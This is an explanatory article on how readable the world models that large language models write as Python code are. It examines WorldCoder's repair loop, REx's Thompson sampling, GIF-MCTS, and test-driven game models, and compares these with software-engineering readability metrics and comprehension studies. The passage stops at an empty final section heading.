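# Readability of world models written as code by large language models

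## What is a world model written as code?

A world model is whatever an agent, such as a robot, a web assistant or a chess program, uses to predict the next state of its environment from the current state and an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, most world models have been neural networks trained on large records of experience. Since 2023, several groups have instead had a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, write the world model as an ordinary program, usually in Python. The agent runs this program, called a code world model, to predict where its actions would lead. Code world models are fast and need little data, and the researchers who build them often add that a person can open the file and read what the agent has learned.

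### States, actions and planning

A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, such as where the agent stands and whether a door is locked. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as moving one square to the right. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state, written T : S × A → S, where S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. A *reward* is a number that measures how well a step served the agent's goal, and a *reward function* computes it from the state, the action and the next state. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built one of the first code world models, with the transition function and the reward function as separate Python functions. A new goal requires only a new reward function, because doors still work the same way when the goal changes.

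An agent with a world model chooses its actions using a *planner*, a search procedure that runs the model forward to compare possible actions. The planner feeds the current state and a candidate action into the transition function, then feeds the predicted state back in with another action, and so on, adding up the predicted rewards. The agent then carries out the first action of the best sequence. In a tiny environment, the planner can try every sequence up to some length. In a larger one it samples sequences, commonly by Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches that have looked good so far. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran 1,000 simulated continuations before every move. A model used this heavily has to run quickly, and the planner treats the model's wrong predictions the same as its correct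 ones.

### A door and a key

The program below is a constructed example. Its level comes from a prompt that Tang and colleagues gave to their language model. The level is a grid of five by five squares, with a wall around the edge and another down the middle. The only gap in the middle wall is a locked door at (2, 2). Coordinates count squares from the left, then from the top, starting at zero. The agent starts at (1, 2), the key is at (1, 3), and the goal is on the other side of the middle wall, at (3, 3). To keep the program short, this example has the agent pick up the key by stepping on it and open the door by walking into it with the key.

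```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

def transition(state, action):
    next_state = dict(state)              # start from a copy
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    x, y = state["agent"]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    locked = target == state["door"] and not state["has_key"]
    if target not in state["walls"] and not locked:
        next_state["agent"] = target
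        if target == state["key"]:
            next_state["has_key"] = True
    return next_state
```

In the starting state, the action "right" gives the move (1, 0), which added to the agent's position (1, 2) makes the target (2, 2). That is the door's square, and the agent has no key, so `locked` is true. The condition on the next line fails, Python skips the lines beneath it, and the function returns the copy of the state unchanged. The prediction is that the agent bumps into the door and stays where it is. With "down", the target is (1, 3), which is neither wall nor door, so the agent moves there. The key lies on that square, so `has_key` becomes true.

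Given a reward function that returns 1 when the agent stands on the goal and 0 otherwise, a planner can solve the level. Four actions give 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves, and exactly one ends on the goal: down, up, right, right, down. The planner finds this sequence by running the rules, although the program contains no instruction to fetch the key first.

Real programs are longer. In the games that Tang and colleagues used, the agent also faces in a direction and needs separate actions to pick things up and to open doors. The program for one such level is roughly a hundred lines long. Board and card games need more functions. Besides those for the transition and the rewards, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists functions that return the legal moves in a state, whose turn it is, and what each player can see.

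### Where else the knowledge could be

In a neural world model, the rule about the door is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network may correctly predict that the agent will bump into the door, but no line of code states the rule. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) points out that such a network does not contain explicit rules, and that when it predicts wrongly there is nothing a person could read or edit "as a law". Interpretability researchers do recover some rules from weights, but by experiment rather than by reading. Neural models also need far more experience. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder had a working model after 50 actions, while the neural methods that Tang and colleagues ran for comparison took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The comparison is lopsided, as they acknowledge, because the language model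 had almost surely encountered Sokoban in its training data.

A language model can also predict each step itself, without a program. WebDreamer, an agent for browsing websites, prompts a language model to describe the page that a click would produce, and uses the description to score the click. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two approaches by where the transition is computed. In WebDreamer the language model computes it, while in a code world model the language model only writes the program that does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, notes that an agent with a finished program can therefore predict without calling the language model.

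A program predicts much faster than a language model. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) timed both on three control tasks. For CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the language model GPT-4 Turbo needed 2.2 seconds per prediction and the program 0.00005 seconds. For a simulated humanoid, the figures were 146.7 and 0.0001 seconds. None of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions was accurate, but this is limited evidence against language models. The tasks call for long lists of numbers, which suit a text model badly, and even the program scored only 0.43 for accuracy on the humanoid task. Li and colleagues report that language models trained on recorded transitions predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in text games with a clear structure.

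A language model's prediction may come in plain English, which is easier to read than Python, but it covers only one state and one action. A program covers every state and action, so a human reader who understands the line about `locked` knows what will happen at that door in every state the level allows. However, code suits a narrower range of environments. Tang and colleagues concede that their states must be symbolic and discrete, "whereas the real world is messy and continuous". When Dainese and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the programs, average accuracy was 0.91 on tasks with a few separate actions and 0.40 on tasks with continuous ones.

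Meta's "CWM" has a confusingly similar name but is a different kind of model. It is a neural network with 32 billion parameters that learned from traces of running Python programs (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025, *CWM*).

### What the authors claim about reading

Tang and colleagues list the benefit in their introduction: code allows "auditing the system's knowledge, because programming languages are designed to be human-interpretable". This argument is about languages in general, and plenty of Python code is hard to read even though Python was designed to be readable. Their evidence about actual programs is a remark that the Sokoban model is "human-understandable", with a pointer to an appendix that prints it. The printed transition function is easy to read, with variables called `pushed_box` and `new_player_x` and an English comment before most steps. But it is a single example chosen by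 the people who built the system, and no outside readers were tested on it. Their NeurIPS abstract doesn't mention interpretability and covers only what they measured, which was sample efficiency, compute use and transfer between environments.

Dainese and colleagues call code "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable". They measured how many recorded transitions the programs predicted correctly, how long a prediction took and how well a planner did with the programs, but they did not measure interpretability. In a note on broader impact, they call code from a language model untrusted and write that a human expert should always check it before anyone uses it. If that is right, these models must be readable to be used safely. Their programs ran from 33 to 94 lines, short enough for an expert to read through.

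Lehrach and colleagues instead name verifiability as the first advantage. The program is a formal specification of a game's rules, so a planner can list the valid moves and avoid illegal ones, "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". This helps the planner without requiring anyone to read the program. Their results support this claim. They turned recorded games into automatic tests and measured transition accuracy, the share of recorded transitions that the program predicts correctly, on 10,000 transitions that the language model had not seen. They obtained correct programs for the five games without hidden information. Accuracy on the unseen transitions was at least 98% for four of the five games with hidden information. For the fifth, gin rummy, it was only 75% according to their table and 79% according to their text, after 500 calls to the language model.

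However, this kind of test would work just as well on a neural network, since it compares only outputs. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examined the same method and found that high accuracy on randomly played games does not certify that a program is good enough to play with. Random play seldom triggers some rules, so a program can get one of them wrong and lose almost no accuracy. A reader might catch the error that the test missed, which is a better argument for readability than any of the three papers makes.

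The claim that world models written as code are readable is now common. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls them "interpretable, composable, and verifiable", and *Code World Model* (2026), which despite its title is about an agent that keeps the state of a video world in code, calls them "inspectable, testable, and revisable". The closest thing to a test of readability is in *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark of world models in a formal planning language. *Text2World* examined the faulty models of one language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand and sorted the errors, for instance separating those that contradicted the task description from those that left something out. This shows that specialists who know the right answer can diagnose a faulty model by reading it, but not how often a reader without the answer could.

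### Three senses of reading a model

"Readable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a reader can follow the text without effort. It can mean comprehension, where the reader can say correctly what the program does, such as what it returns for a given input. Or it can mean that the reader can tell what the agent believes, meaning only which expectations its choices rest on. Code can be readable in one of these senses but not another, as a few lines from WorldCoder show.

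In one level, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. The finished program, which Tang and colleagues print in full, has a function called `toggle_door` that opens a door in front of the agent if it has the same colour as the object the agent is carrying. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow it. If the agent tries the door with empty hands, the program crashes instead of leaving the door shut, because it tries to read the colour of an object that is not there. If the agent carries a yellow ball to a yellow door, the door opens, because the function compares colours without checking that the object is a key. An earlier draft included that check and a later rewrite dropped it, but the agent still solved the level.

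The agent believes that balls open doors in the modest sense that its planner would act on that rule. But the code doesn't show how firmly the agent's experience supports a rule. Tang and colleagues require their program to fit the recorded transitions and also to be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it must be able to reach a reward. When the agent's experience contains no route to the goal, the language model has to invent one. In this same level, it wrote rules for picking up, dropping and unlocking things before the agent had done any of them, and these invented rules look exactly like the ones learned from experience.

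The agent may also rely on information outside the executable part of the file. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games and keeps hypotheses and explanations in English alongside its program. Removing the stored English, including the comments in the code, lowered the score on one game from 91.1 to 7.9. Removing the rest of the English but keeping the comments gave a score of 7.4. This is only one game, but someone who had read only that agent's Python, including the comments, would have missed most of what made it play well.

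One question about code world models is whether they stay readable after repeated patching. A language model rarely writes a correct program on the first attempt, so it is given the predictions that failed and revises the code to correct them. Tang and colleagues see this as a strength, because the program can grow a little with each failed case. But a program that grows by adding exceptions may become hard to understand as a whole, even if each exception is easy to follow.

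The second question is whether the readability belongs to the program or to its style, meaning the names, comments and layout that can change without changing the behaviour. In the door-and-key program, one could consistently rename `locked` to `q`, `has_key` to `h` and `target` to `t`, and delete the comment. Every prediction would be the same and the planner would find the same five moves, but a human would find the program much harder to read. In WorldCoder, some of the helpful names, `Key`, `Door` and `Agent`, were already in the template that Tang and colleagues gave the language model to fill in.

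## How does a language model write and repair such a program?

Shortly before the first code world models, several groups had language models write planning rules. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) used the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, unlocking a door could have the preconditions that the agent holds the key and stands next to the door, and the effect that the door is unlocked. Dainese and colleagues note that this approach needs a ready-made vocabulary of facts about the environment, such as "holds the key", and that its plans consist of high-level actions that a separate controller has to carry out. Tang and colleagues note that the rules also come mainly from descriptions in English rather than from the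 agent's own experience. Code world models also use recorded transitions from that experience, and the systems below differ mostly in how they use those transitions to test and repair the program.

### WorldCoder's loop

WorldCoder begins with an empty program. The agent acts at random for at least ten steps and records each transition, along with the reward, the current goal and whether the episode ended. The system then puts seven of these transitions, picked at random, into a prompt. Each one shows the grid before and after an action, with a line in English describing the difference, such as "Nothing happened". A template follows, with classes for walls, doors and keys, two functions for looking up objects, and an unfinished `transition` function. GPT-4 completes the template and then writes a reward function from a second prompt of the same kind.

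Next, the system runs the program on all the recorded transitions and checks two constraints. The first is that the program must fit the data. For every recorded transition, the program's transition function T̂ must satisfy T̂(s, a) = s′, and its reward function R̂ must satisfy R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d), where r is the reward and d records whether the episode ended.

The second constraint, the optimism mentioned earlier, is that the goal must be reachable according to the program. From the starting state s₀, there must be some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ, with predicted states T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ, whose last step ends the episode with a positive reward. At this stage, the route doesn't have to work in the real environment.

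Without the second constraint, the loop could stop almost at once, because a program that leaves out nearly everything can fit early data perfectly. Tang and colleagues show this with the level in which the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. At first the agent managed only to turn on the spot. GPT-4 wrote rules for turning left and right, and a comment that the other actions seemed to have no effect. This program fit the data but was useless for planning.

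Since the program contained no route to a reward, GPT-4 had to add one. It wrote a rule, unsupported by any recorded transition, that the agent moves forward unless there is a wall ahead. The planner then sent the agent at the locked door, and the agent stayed where it was, which gave the system a failed prediction to put into the next prompt. A refinement prompt contains the current program, a transition that it gets wrong, the wrong prediction or error message, and a few transitions that it gets right. In response, GPT-4 added a check for locked doors.

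The same thing happened with picking up objects. The first invented rule let the agent pick up an object on its own square, so the planner had the agent try to step onto the key, which the game does not allow. After a few more rounds, the agent got the box, within 100 actions in total. WorldCoder failed on this level without the second constraint, and PPO, a standard neural method, had not solved it after 300 million actions.

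Tang and colleagues also prove that the agent reaches the goal after at most D × (K + 1) actions. D is the distance in steps between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which none is redundant, meaning that for each transition some program explains all the others but not that one. The bound holds because an agent following a plan either reaches the goal or encounters a wrong prediction within D steps, and a wrong prediction always involves a transition whose outcome the earlier ones did not determine. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a perfect planner, and a language model that always finds a program satisfying both constraints. It guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal, so the program may still contain wrong rules at that point, such as the one that lets a yellow ball open a yellow door.

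The loop stops once a program satisfies both constraints. It restarts when a new observation contradicts the program or when a new goal is unreachable under the program. On Sokoban, building the model took about 400,000 tokens, which cost around $15.

### Choosing which program to repair

A language model can answer the same refinement prompt in many ways, and each answer may need refinement in turn. The candidates therefore form a tree with no limit on its depth or width. A search that always refines the best program so far may use all its model calls on one that is nearly right but hard to correct. WorldCoder handles this with a search procedure called REx, which Tang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024).

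REx gives each program a score h between 0 and 1. In its general form, h is the share of tests the program passes. The revised WorldCoder also counts whether the goal is reachable, but only for programs that already fit all the data. Suppose the agent has 50 recorded transitions, all from episodes with the same starting state and goal. A program that fits 45 of them scores 45/51, or 0.88. A program that fits all 50 scores 1 if it has a route to the goal and 50/51 if it doesn't. A program that fits 49 scores 49/51 whether or not it has a route.

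The search does not know how likely a given program is to become correct at the next refinement, so it represents that chance by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has the mean a/(a + b) and becomes narrower as a and b grow. For a program that the search has refined N times without reaching a correct one, REx uses

Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N),

where C is a constant that sets how much weight the score carries. Before the first refinement N is 0, which gives the prior Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h)). REx then draws one random number from each program's distribution and refines the program with the highest draw. This method, Thompson sampling, usually picks the most promising candidate but gives every candidate some chance.

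Take two candidates and C = 5. Program A has h = 0.8 and program B has h = 0.4.

| | Program A | Program B | Chance that REx picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither refined yet | Beta(5, 2), mean 0.71 | Beta(3, 4), mean 0.43 | 88% |
| A refined 4 times | Beta(5, 6), mean 0.45 | Beta(3, 4), mean 0.43 | 55% |
| A refined 5 times | Beta(5, 7), mean 0.42 | Beta(3, 4), mean 0.43 | 48% |

(The general formula for the mean is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N). The published paper prints 2C instead of C in the denominator, which does not match its own distribution.)

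Tang, Hu and colleagues found that C = 20 worked well across their harder benchmarks. With that value, REx would pick A first in more than 99% of draws, and A's mean would fall below B's only after 20 refinements. A refinement counts as a failure whenever the new program is not fully correct, even if it is better than the old one. The improved program still joins the candidates, with its own, higher h. The empty program also remains a candidate, so the search can start again from scratch.

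REx was tested on programming puzzles, visual puzzles and a software verification task, not on world models. On the harder benchmarks it needed up to five times fewer language model calls than simpler strategies, but it had usually solved only modestly more problems by the time the budget ran out.

### Generating, improving and fixing

Dainese and colleagues write their programs before the agent starts to act. The language model receives an English description of the environment, and the tests come from a fixed set of about ten episodes of up to 100 steps each. Their method, GIF-MCTS, uses Monte Carlo tree search to write the program. Tang, Hu and colleagues had considered this kind of search but rejected it because a program has endless possible corrections, and following a chain of them to its end would take too many calls to the language model.

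GIF-MCTS avoids the problem by splitting each program in two. The opening lines count as settled, and the rest is one possible way of finishing the program, which the system needs in order to run it. The search can then take three kinds of action:

- *Generate* keeps the settled lines and asks the language model for a new ending. Two more lines then become settled.
- *Improve* shows the language model the whole program with one wrong prediction, and asks it to explain the mistake and correct it.
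- *Fix* shows it a program that crashes, with the error message, and asks for a working version.

The search can only fix a program that crashes, and it allows three attempts in a row. When a program runs, the search chooses between generating and improving with a standard formula, which adds the average score an action has led to so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the search has tried that action. The search follows the highest total from node to node until it reaches an action it has not tried. It then calls the language model once, tests the new program and uses the result to update the averages along the path. A crashing program gets a temporary value while it has attempts left, because with a score of 0 the search would soon stop visiting it, even if its only fault was a missing import.

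The score is the program's average accuracy over the recorded transitions, with equal weight given to predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode ended. This gives a lot of partial credit. In a game where one step in a hundred earns a reward and ends the episode, a program that always answers "no reward, not finished" would score 0.66 even if it got every state wrong.

On a benchmark of 18 control tasks, Dainese and colleagues compared GIF-MCTS with their own version of WorldCoder's original algorithm, giving both the same number of calls to the language model. With the open model Llama 3 and 50 calls, GIF-MCTS reached an accuracy of 0.84 on tasks with discrete actions, and WorldCoder reached 0.79. With GPT-4 Turbo and 10 calls, GIF-MCTS reached the accuracies given earlier, 0.91 on tasks with discrete actions and 0.40 on tasks with continuous actions. WorldCoder reached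 0.87 and 0.24, though the difference on tasks with discrete actions was well within the margin of error.

The gap was wider on a simplified version of *Read to Fight Monsters*, a grid game in which the agent must learn from a manual which item defeats which monster. After 50 calls, GPT-4 Turbo had written a perfect program with GIF-MCTS, while its program with WorldCoder scored 0.64. An agent that planned with the WorldCoder program did no better than one acting at random. Planning also suffered more across the 18 tasks than the accuracy figures suggest. Dainese and colleagues often attribute this to wrong predictions about when an episode ends, which few recorded transitions test.

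"Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search" suggests that GIF-MCTS does better than WorldCoder because it produces more varied programs, whereas WorldCoder writes one program and then only refines it. GIF-MCTS did worse without its generate action, which supports this explanation. But the test used a reconstruction of WorldCoder's first version, and REx as published can return to the empty program. The comparison may therefore make WorldCoder look less flexible than it now is.

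### Tests made from game records

Lehrach and colleagues start with a game's rules in English and five recorded games. They turn every step of those games into unit tests, which are small automatic checks on the program. The tests compare the program's next state, observations, rewards and legal moves with those in the recorded game, and fail if they differ or the program crashes. After a failure, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the stack trace, a report of where in the code the error arose. Repair ends when the program passes every test or the budget of calls runs out.

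For the games with hidden information, the number of calls varied enormously:

| Game | Average calls | Accuracy on the recorded games | Accuracy on unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 100% | 99.77% |
| Quadranto | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 100% | 98.27% |
| Hand of war | 144 | 100% | 98.14% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 78.16% | 74.55% |

The number of possible moves does not explain the differences. Bargaining has 121 actions and Hand of war only 16, but Hand of war took six times as many calls. Novelty does not explain them by itself either, since Lehrach and colleagues invented both Hand of war and Quadranto for the study. They attribute the trouble with gin rummy to its scoring, in which players knock, lay off cards on each other's melds, count what is left over and check for an undercut. A program has to get this whole procedure right, and five recorded games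 contain few examples of it. Unlike the programs for the other four games, the one for gin rummy never passed its own tests. More recorded games might not have helped, because the language model had not written a program that fit the ones it had.

In these games the planner also has to guess what it can't see, such as the opponent's cards, so the language model writes an *inference function*. This function takes everything one player has seen and done and returns a possible history of the game. To test the guess, the system replays that history in the world model and checks that the player would have seen the same things. On unseen games, the guesses passed at least 98% of the time for three games, 94% for Hand of war and 54% for gin rummy.

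These results came from recorded games in which the hidden cards were revealed afterwards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder version where the cards stay hidden. They had to drop every test that compares hidden states, and kept only the tests of what the player observed and a check for crashes. Hand of war now took 338 calls. The inference function for Bargaining passed 67% of tests on unseen games, down from 100%, and the one for gin rummy passed less than 10%.

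The remaining tests let the program represent the hidden part of the game in any way that reproduces the observations. The agent played Hand of war better under these tests, and Lehrach and colleagues suspect that this freedom allowed a simpler program. But it also means that a variable in such a program need not match anything in the real game, whatever its name suggests.

### Patches, rewrites and abandoned branches

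The language model can change any amount of the program. Every action in GIF-MCTS produces a complete program, and Lehrach and colleagues ask for a new world model after each failure. But a patch is usually safer than a full rewrite, which could make the program fail any of the tests it already passes. A patch leaves most of the program unchanged, so most of the predictions that were right stay right.

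In the level with the door and the box, WorldCoder's rule for moving forward went through both kinds of change. In the first version, only walls blocked the agent. After the agent bumped into the locked door, GPT-4 patched the rule by adding a separate check for locked doors and keeping the line about walls as it was. After the agent failed to step onto the key, GPT-4 replaced both lines with a rule that anything in front of the agent blocks it, except an unlocked door. This made the rule more general and easier to grasp, but the score didn't require it, because a third check, for keys, would have fixed the failed prediction just as well. The final program has yet another version, a function that lists six kinds of object that block the agent.

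A rewrite also improved the reward function for the same level. GPT-4's first attempt was a guess with five branches. One gave a point for each step towards the box, and another gave 100 points for picking up something green. The rewritten function returns 1 if the agent is carrying a green box and 0 otherwise.

How much a language model can rewrite also depends on what its prompt contains. Lehrach and colleagues compared two arrangements. A *conversation* adds each failed test to the end of one long exchange, so the prompt includes all earlier versions and errors. *Tree search*, which follows REx, starts each call with a fresh prompt that contains one program, the instructions and the stack trace of one failed test. If a series of repairs stops making progress, the search can go back to an older program, whereas a conversation continues from the latest one unless the language model starts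 over.

Both arrangements worked very well on the five games without hidden information. Lehrach and colleagues then used tree search for the harder games because it can backtrack, so they did not compare the two on the games where backtracking would matter most. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) suggests that the two may differ less than they appear to. It argues that a language model that sees its past attempts and their test results already approximates Thompson sampling, because its training data include many software histories in which failed attempts lead to a working solution. The evidence for this is indirect, namely that the programs stayed varied while gradually converging over successive rounds. The analysis also assumes that the language model writes its own tests, whereas the tests of a code world model come from recorded experience.

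The two arrangements may well affect the code differently, although none of these papers examined this. In a conversation, the language model has the failure that led to each special case in its context. In tree search, it gets the special case without this history, and may be less likely to remove or merge a branch whose purpose is unclear. A person reading the finished file also lacks this history, unless a comment gives the reason for the branch.

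### What the tests reward

None of the scores that guide these searches measures length, simplicity or readability. WorldCoder counts the transitions a program explains and checks whether the goal is reachable, GIF-MCTS uses its three-part accuracy, and Lehrach and colleagues use the share of unit tests passed. For the function that estimates how good a position is, Lehrach and colleagues have no correct answer to test against, so they choose among several versions with a tournament, which also measures only performance. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, likewise describes GIF-MCTS as selecting the versions that "best explain" the recorded transitions.

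REx is therefore equally likely to refine a 40-line program and a 400-line program next if they have the same h and have been refined the same number of times. A small penalty for length would break such ties, but it would not make REx select the clearer of two correct programs, because REx returns the first correct program it finds.

In principle, a program with no rules could pass the tests. A table that lists the next state for every recorded state and action fits the data perfectly, and adding one invented route to the goal would also satisfy WorldCoder's second constraint. Dainese and colleagues guarded against this danger in a separate experiment on programming puzzles by showing the language model examples from only half of the tests, so that it could not pass simply by returning memorised answers.

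There is some pressure towards general rules in WorldCoder, because its agent keeps acting and a table would fail at the first state it does not contain. Language models also tend to write rules rather than tables when prompted for the logic of a game, as they are in WorldCoder's first prompt. That prompt requires code that runs and follows the template, and it allows helper functions, but it contains no request for short or clear code. General rules can be badly written, so a program that predicts well in new situations may still be difficult to read.

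Later repair methods mostly use the same kind of score. Tang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they "merely use the pass-rates of the programs to guide the search", and propose taking the program's text into account. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes other recent searches as relying on numerical scores and search statistics, and presents a method close to that proposal, CodeTriage, which also uses the content of a proposed edit to decide whether to pursue it. But CodeTriage learns from which edits led to a working program and how many repairs that took, so it would favour readable code only if such code were easier for a language model to repair.

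The longest program that Tang and colleagues print models AlfWorld, a simulated household, in more than 250 lines. They call it "an adequate model of how AlfWorld works", but it still contains redundant code. Three of its functions, `open_state`, `open_receptacle` and `open_receptacle_if_closed`, do the same thing, and two functions for cooling objects are unused because the transition function uses a third.

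The heating code has a worse fault. The program contains a complete function for heating something in a microwave, but the transition function never calls it. It instead calls `move_and_heat`, which contains only a comment that a "similar implementation as before is assumed". If the planner tried to heat an egg, the program would return nothing instead of the next state. A single recorded transition with a heating action would have exposed this fault, so the data for this program presumably had none. The duplicates don't change any prediction, so no recorded transition could reveal them.

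Tang and colleagues call their way of growing the program "very basic", and suggest that future systems could build a library of shared functions and reorganise their code around it. Dainese and colleagues suggest dividing the program into smaller functions that a language model could rewrite one at a time, though they propose this because environments change rather than to make the code more readable. In the published systems, any tidiness in the program comes from how the language model happens to write.

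## How can one tell whether a program is readable?

Software engineering researchers measure readability by asking people to rate code, testing what people understand after reading it, or computing a score from its text. Nearly all their evidence comes from ordinary software, mostly short pieces of Java, so it applies only indirectly to code world models.

### Asking people to rate code

In the best-known early study, published by Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer in 2010, 121 students rated 100 short pieces of Java on a scale from 1 to 5. Buse and Weimer defined readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand" (quoted in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, 2025). They also trained a model to predict the ratings from 25 features of the text, such as indentation and line length. A later model by Posnett and colleagues was more accurate with only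 three features, according to Ye, Ran and colleagues in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026).

People disagree a lot about how readable a program is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the readability ratings that nine computer science students gave to 124 Java methods. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.23 among the nine students. It was 0.40 between each student and the median of the other eight, because a median evens out individual taste. One person's opinion is therefore weak evidence that a program is readable.

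Models trained on ratings also transfer badly from one collection of code to another. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) tested several on six collections with 1,100 rated samples in total. The predictions of Posnett's model had a rank correlation of 0.75 with Buse and Weimer's ratings, but only 0.32 with the ratings in a collection from the software company JetBrains. Another established model's correlation fell from 0.62 on its own collection to −0.05 on JetBrains's. Wang and Barr's own model did better, with at least 0.54 on every collection, though they had used all six to choose its features.

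One of their examples shows how such a model can go wrong. It is a very short program that works out the day of the week, with the month offsets hidden in a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established readability models ranked it more readable than at least 74% of the samples.

Even a perfect prediction of ratings would not show whether readers understood the code correctly. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four tidy lines that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. The names are clear, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell what happens if there is no cookie. WorldCoder's `toggle_door` has the same problem. It would probably get good ratings, but many readers would probably assume that it requires a key.

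### Testing what readers understand

A comprehension test gives people a program and a task, and records how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code*, collected data from ten studies with 16 to 259 participants each. In four, participants worked out a program's output by hand. In others, they had to answer questions, fill in missing code or find a bug. Some researchers instead ask participants to change the program, which is closer to what a maintainer does but also tests the ability to write code.

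These tasks measure different things. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an analysis of a first-year Java exam in which students did worse at tracing code by hand when it had more branches and deeper nesting. No such measure of complexity was significantly related to how well they explained a program in plain English. Likewise, a reader could trace a world model line by line to find the next state for one state and action without understanding the rule.

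Evaluators have to consider reading time and errors together, because people can make up for difficult code by reading it more slowly. Scalabrino and colleagues combine the two in one score, A × (1 − t/t_max), where A is the share of questions about a method that a reader answers correctly, t is the time they spend reading it and t_max is the longest time anyone spent on it. A reader who answers two of three questions correctly scores 0.33 if they take half the longest time and 0 if they take the longest time.

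Their study also shows how much readers' confidence can differ from their understanding. In it, 63 people, including 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers, read up to eight Java methods each, for a total of 444 readings. Most of the methods had 30 to 70 lines, about the size of the world models that Dainese and colleagues generated. Participants said they understood the method in 69.5% of the readings, but they answered at least two of the three questions correctly in only 50.2%.

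Those questions were about what a name in the method meant and what two of its calls were for. None was about what the method would return for a given input. A world model's output is its prediction, so a test of its readers would need questions about output.

### Counting branches

Since tests with people are slow and expensive, programmers often rely on numbers computed from the code. The most common is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For ordinary code it equals the number of decision points plus one. The transition function in the door-and-key program has two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. The three paths are a blocked move, a move to an ordinary square and a move onto the key. Some tools also count each `and` as a decision. The program has two, one in the line that defines `locked` and one in the first `if`, which brings the total to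 5.

Cognitive complexity, which the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, is meant to reflect how hard code is to read. It adds one point for each break in the straight flow of the code, such as a condition, a loop or a sequence of logical operators. A nested condition or loop gets an extra point for each level of nesting. In the door-and-key program, the outer `if` adds 1, the inner `if` adds 2, and the two uses of `and` add 1 each, so the total is again 5.

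The two measures diverge when code is deeply nested. Ten simple `if` statements in a row have a cyclomatic complexity of 11 and a cognitive complexity of 10. If each is nested inside the one before it, the cyclomatic complexity is still 11, but the cognitive complexity is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. Neither measure depends on names or comments, so renaming `locked` to `q` would leave both totals for the door-and-key program unchanged.

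### Do the numbers predict understanding?

Scalabrino and colleagues compared their 444 readings with 121 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, existing readability scores, the quality of the documentation and the reader's experience. They dropped metrics that nearly duplicated others, and 51 of the remaining 73 were unrelated to any of their measures of understanding. The strongest correlation was about 0.16 in size (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). One of the two metrics that reached it measures how closely the words in a method are related. Unexpectedly, readers did slightly worse on the more coherent methods. Combining the metrics helped somewhat, but the best model for predicting whether a reader would pass was still wrong in a third of cases.

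Muñoz Barón and colleagues found more support for cognitive complexity. Their ten studies included 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Rating of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Share of correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |

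The two results differ partly because the studies analyzed their data differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all readers of a piece of code before computing correlations, which removes the differences between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues kept each reading separate, and in their data scores varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. We can therefore learn something about a program from an average, but little about whether a particular reader will understand it.

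Cognitive complexity is thus a fair guide to how long code takes to read, although complex code also tends to be longer, and longer code takes more time to read even when it is clear. It is a poor guide to whether readers answer questions about the code correctly, which matters more when an expert has to check a world model before use. The same limit applies to measures built on cyclomatic complexity, such as structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. These measures describe how the code is arranged, so whether readers understand it has to be tested separately.

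### Language models as readers

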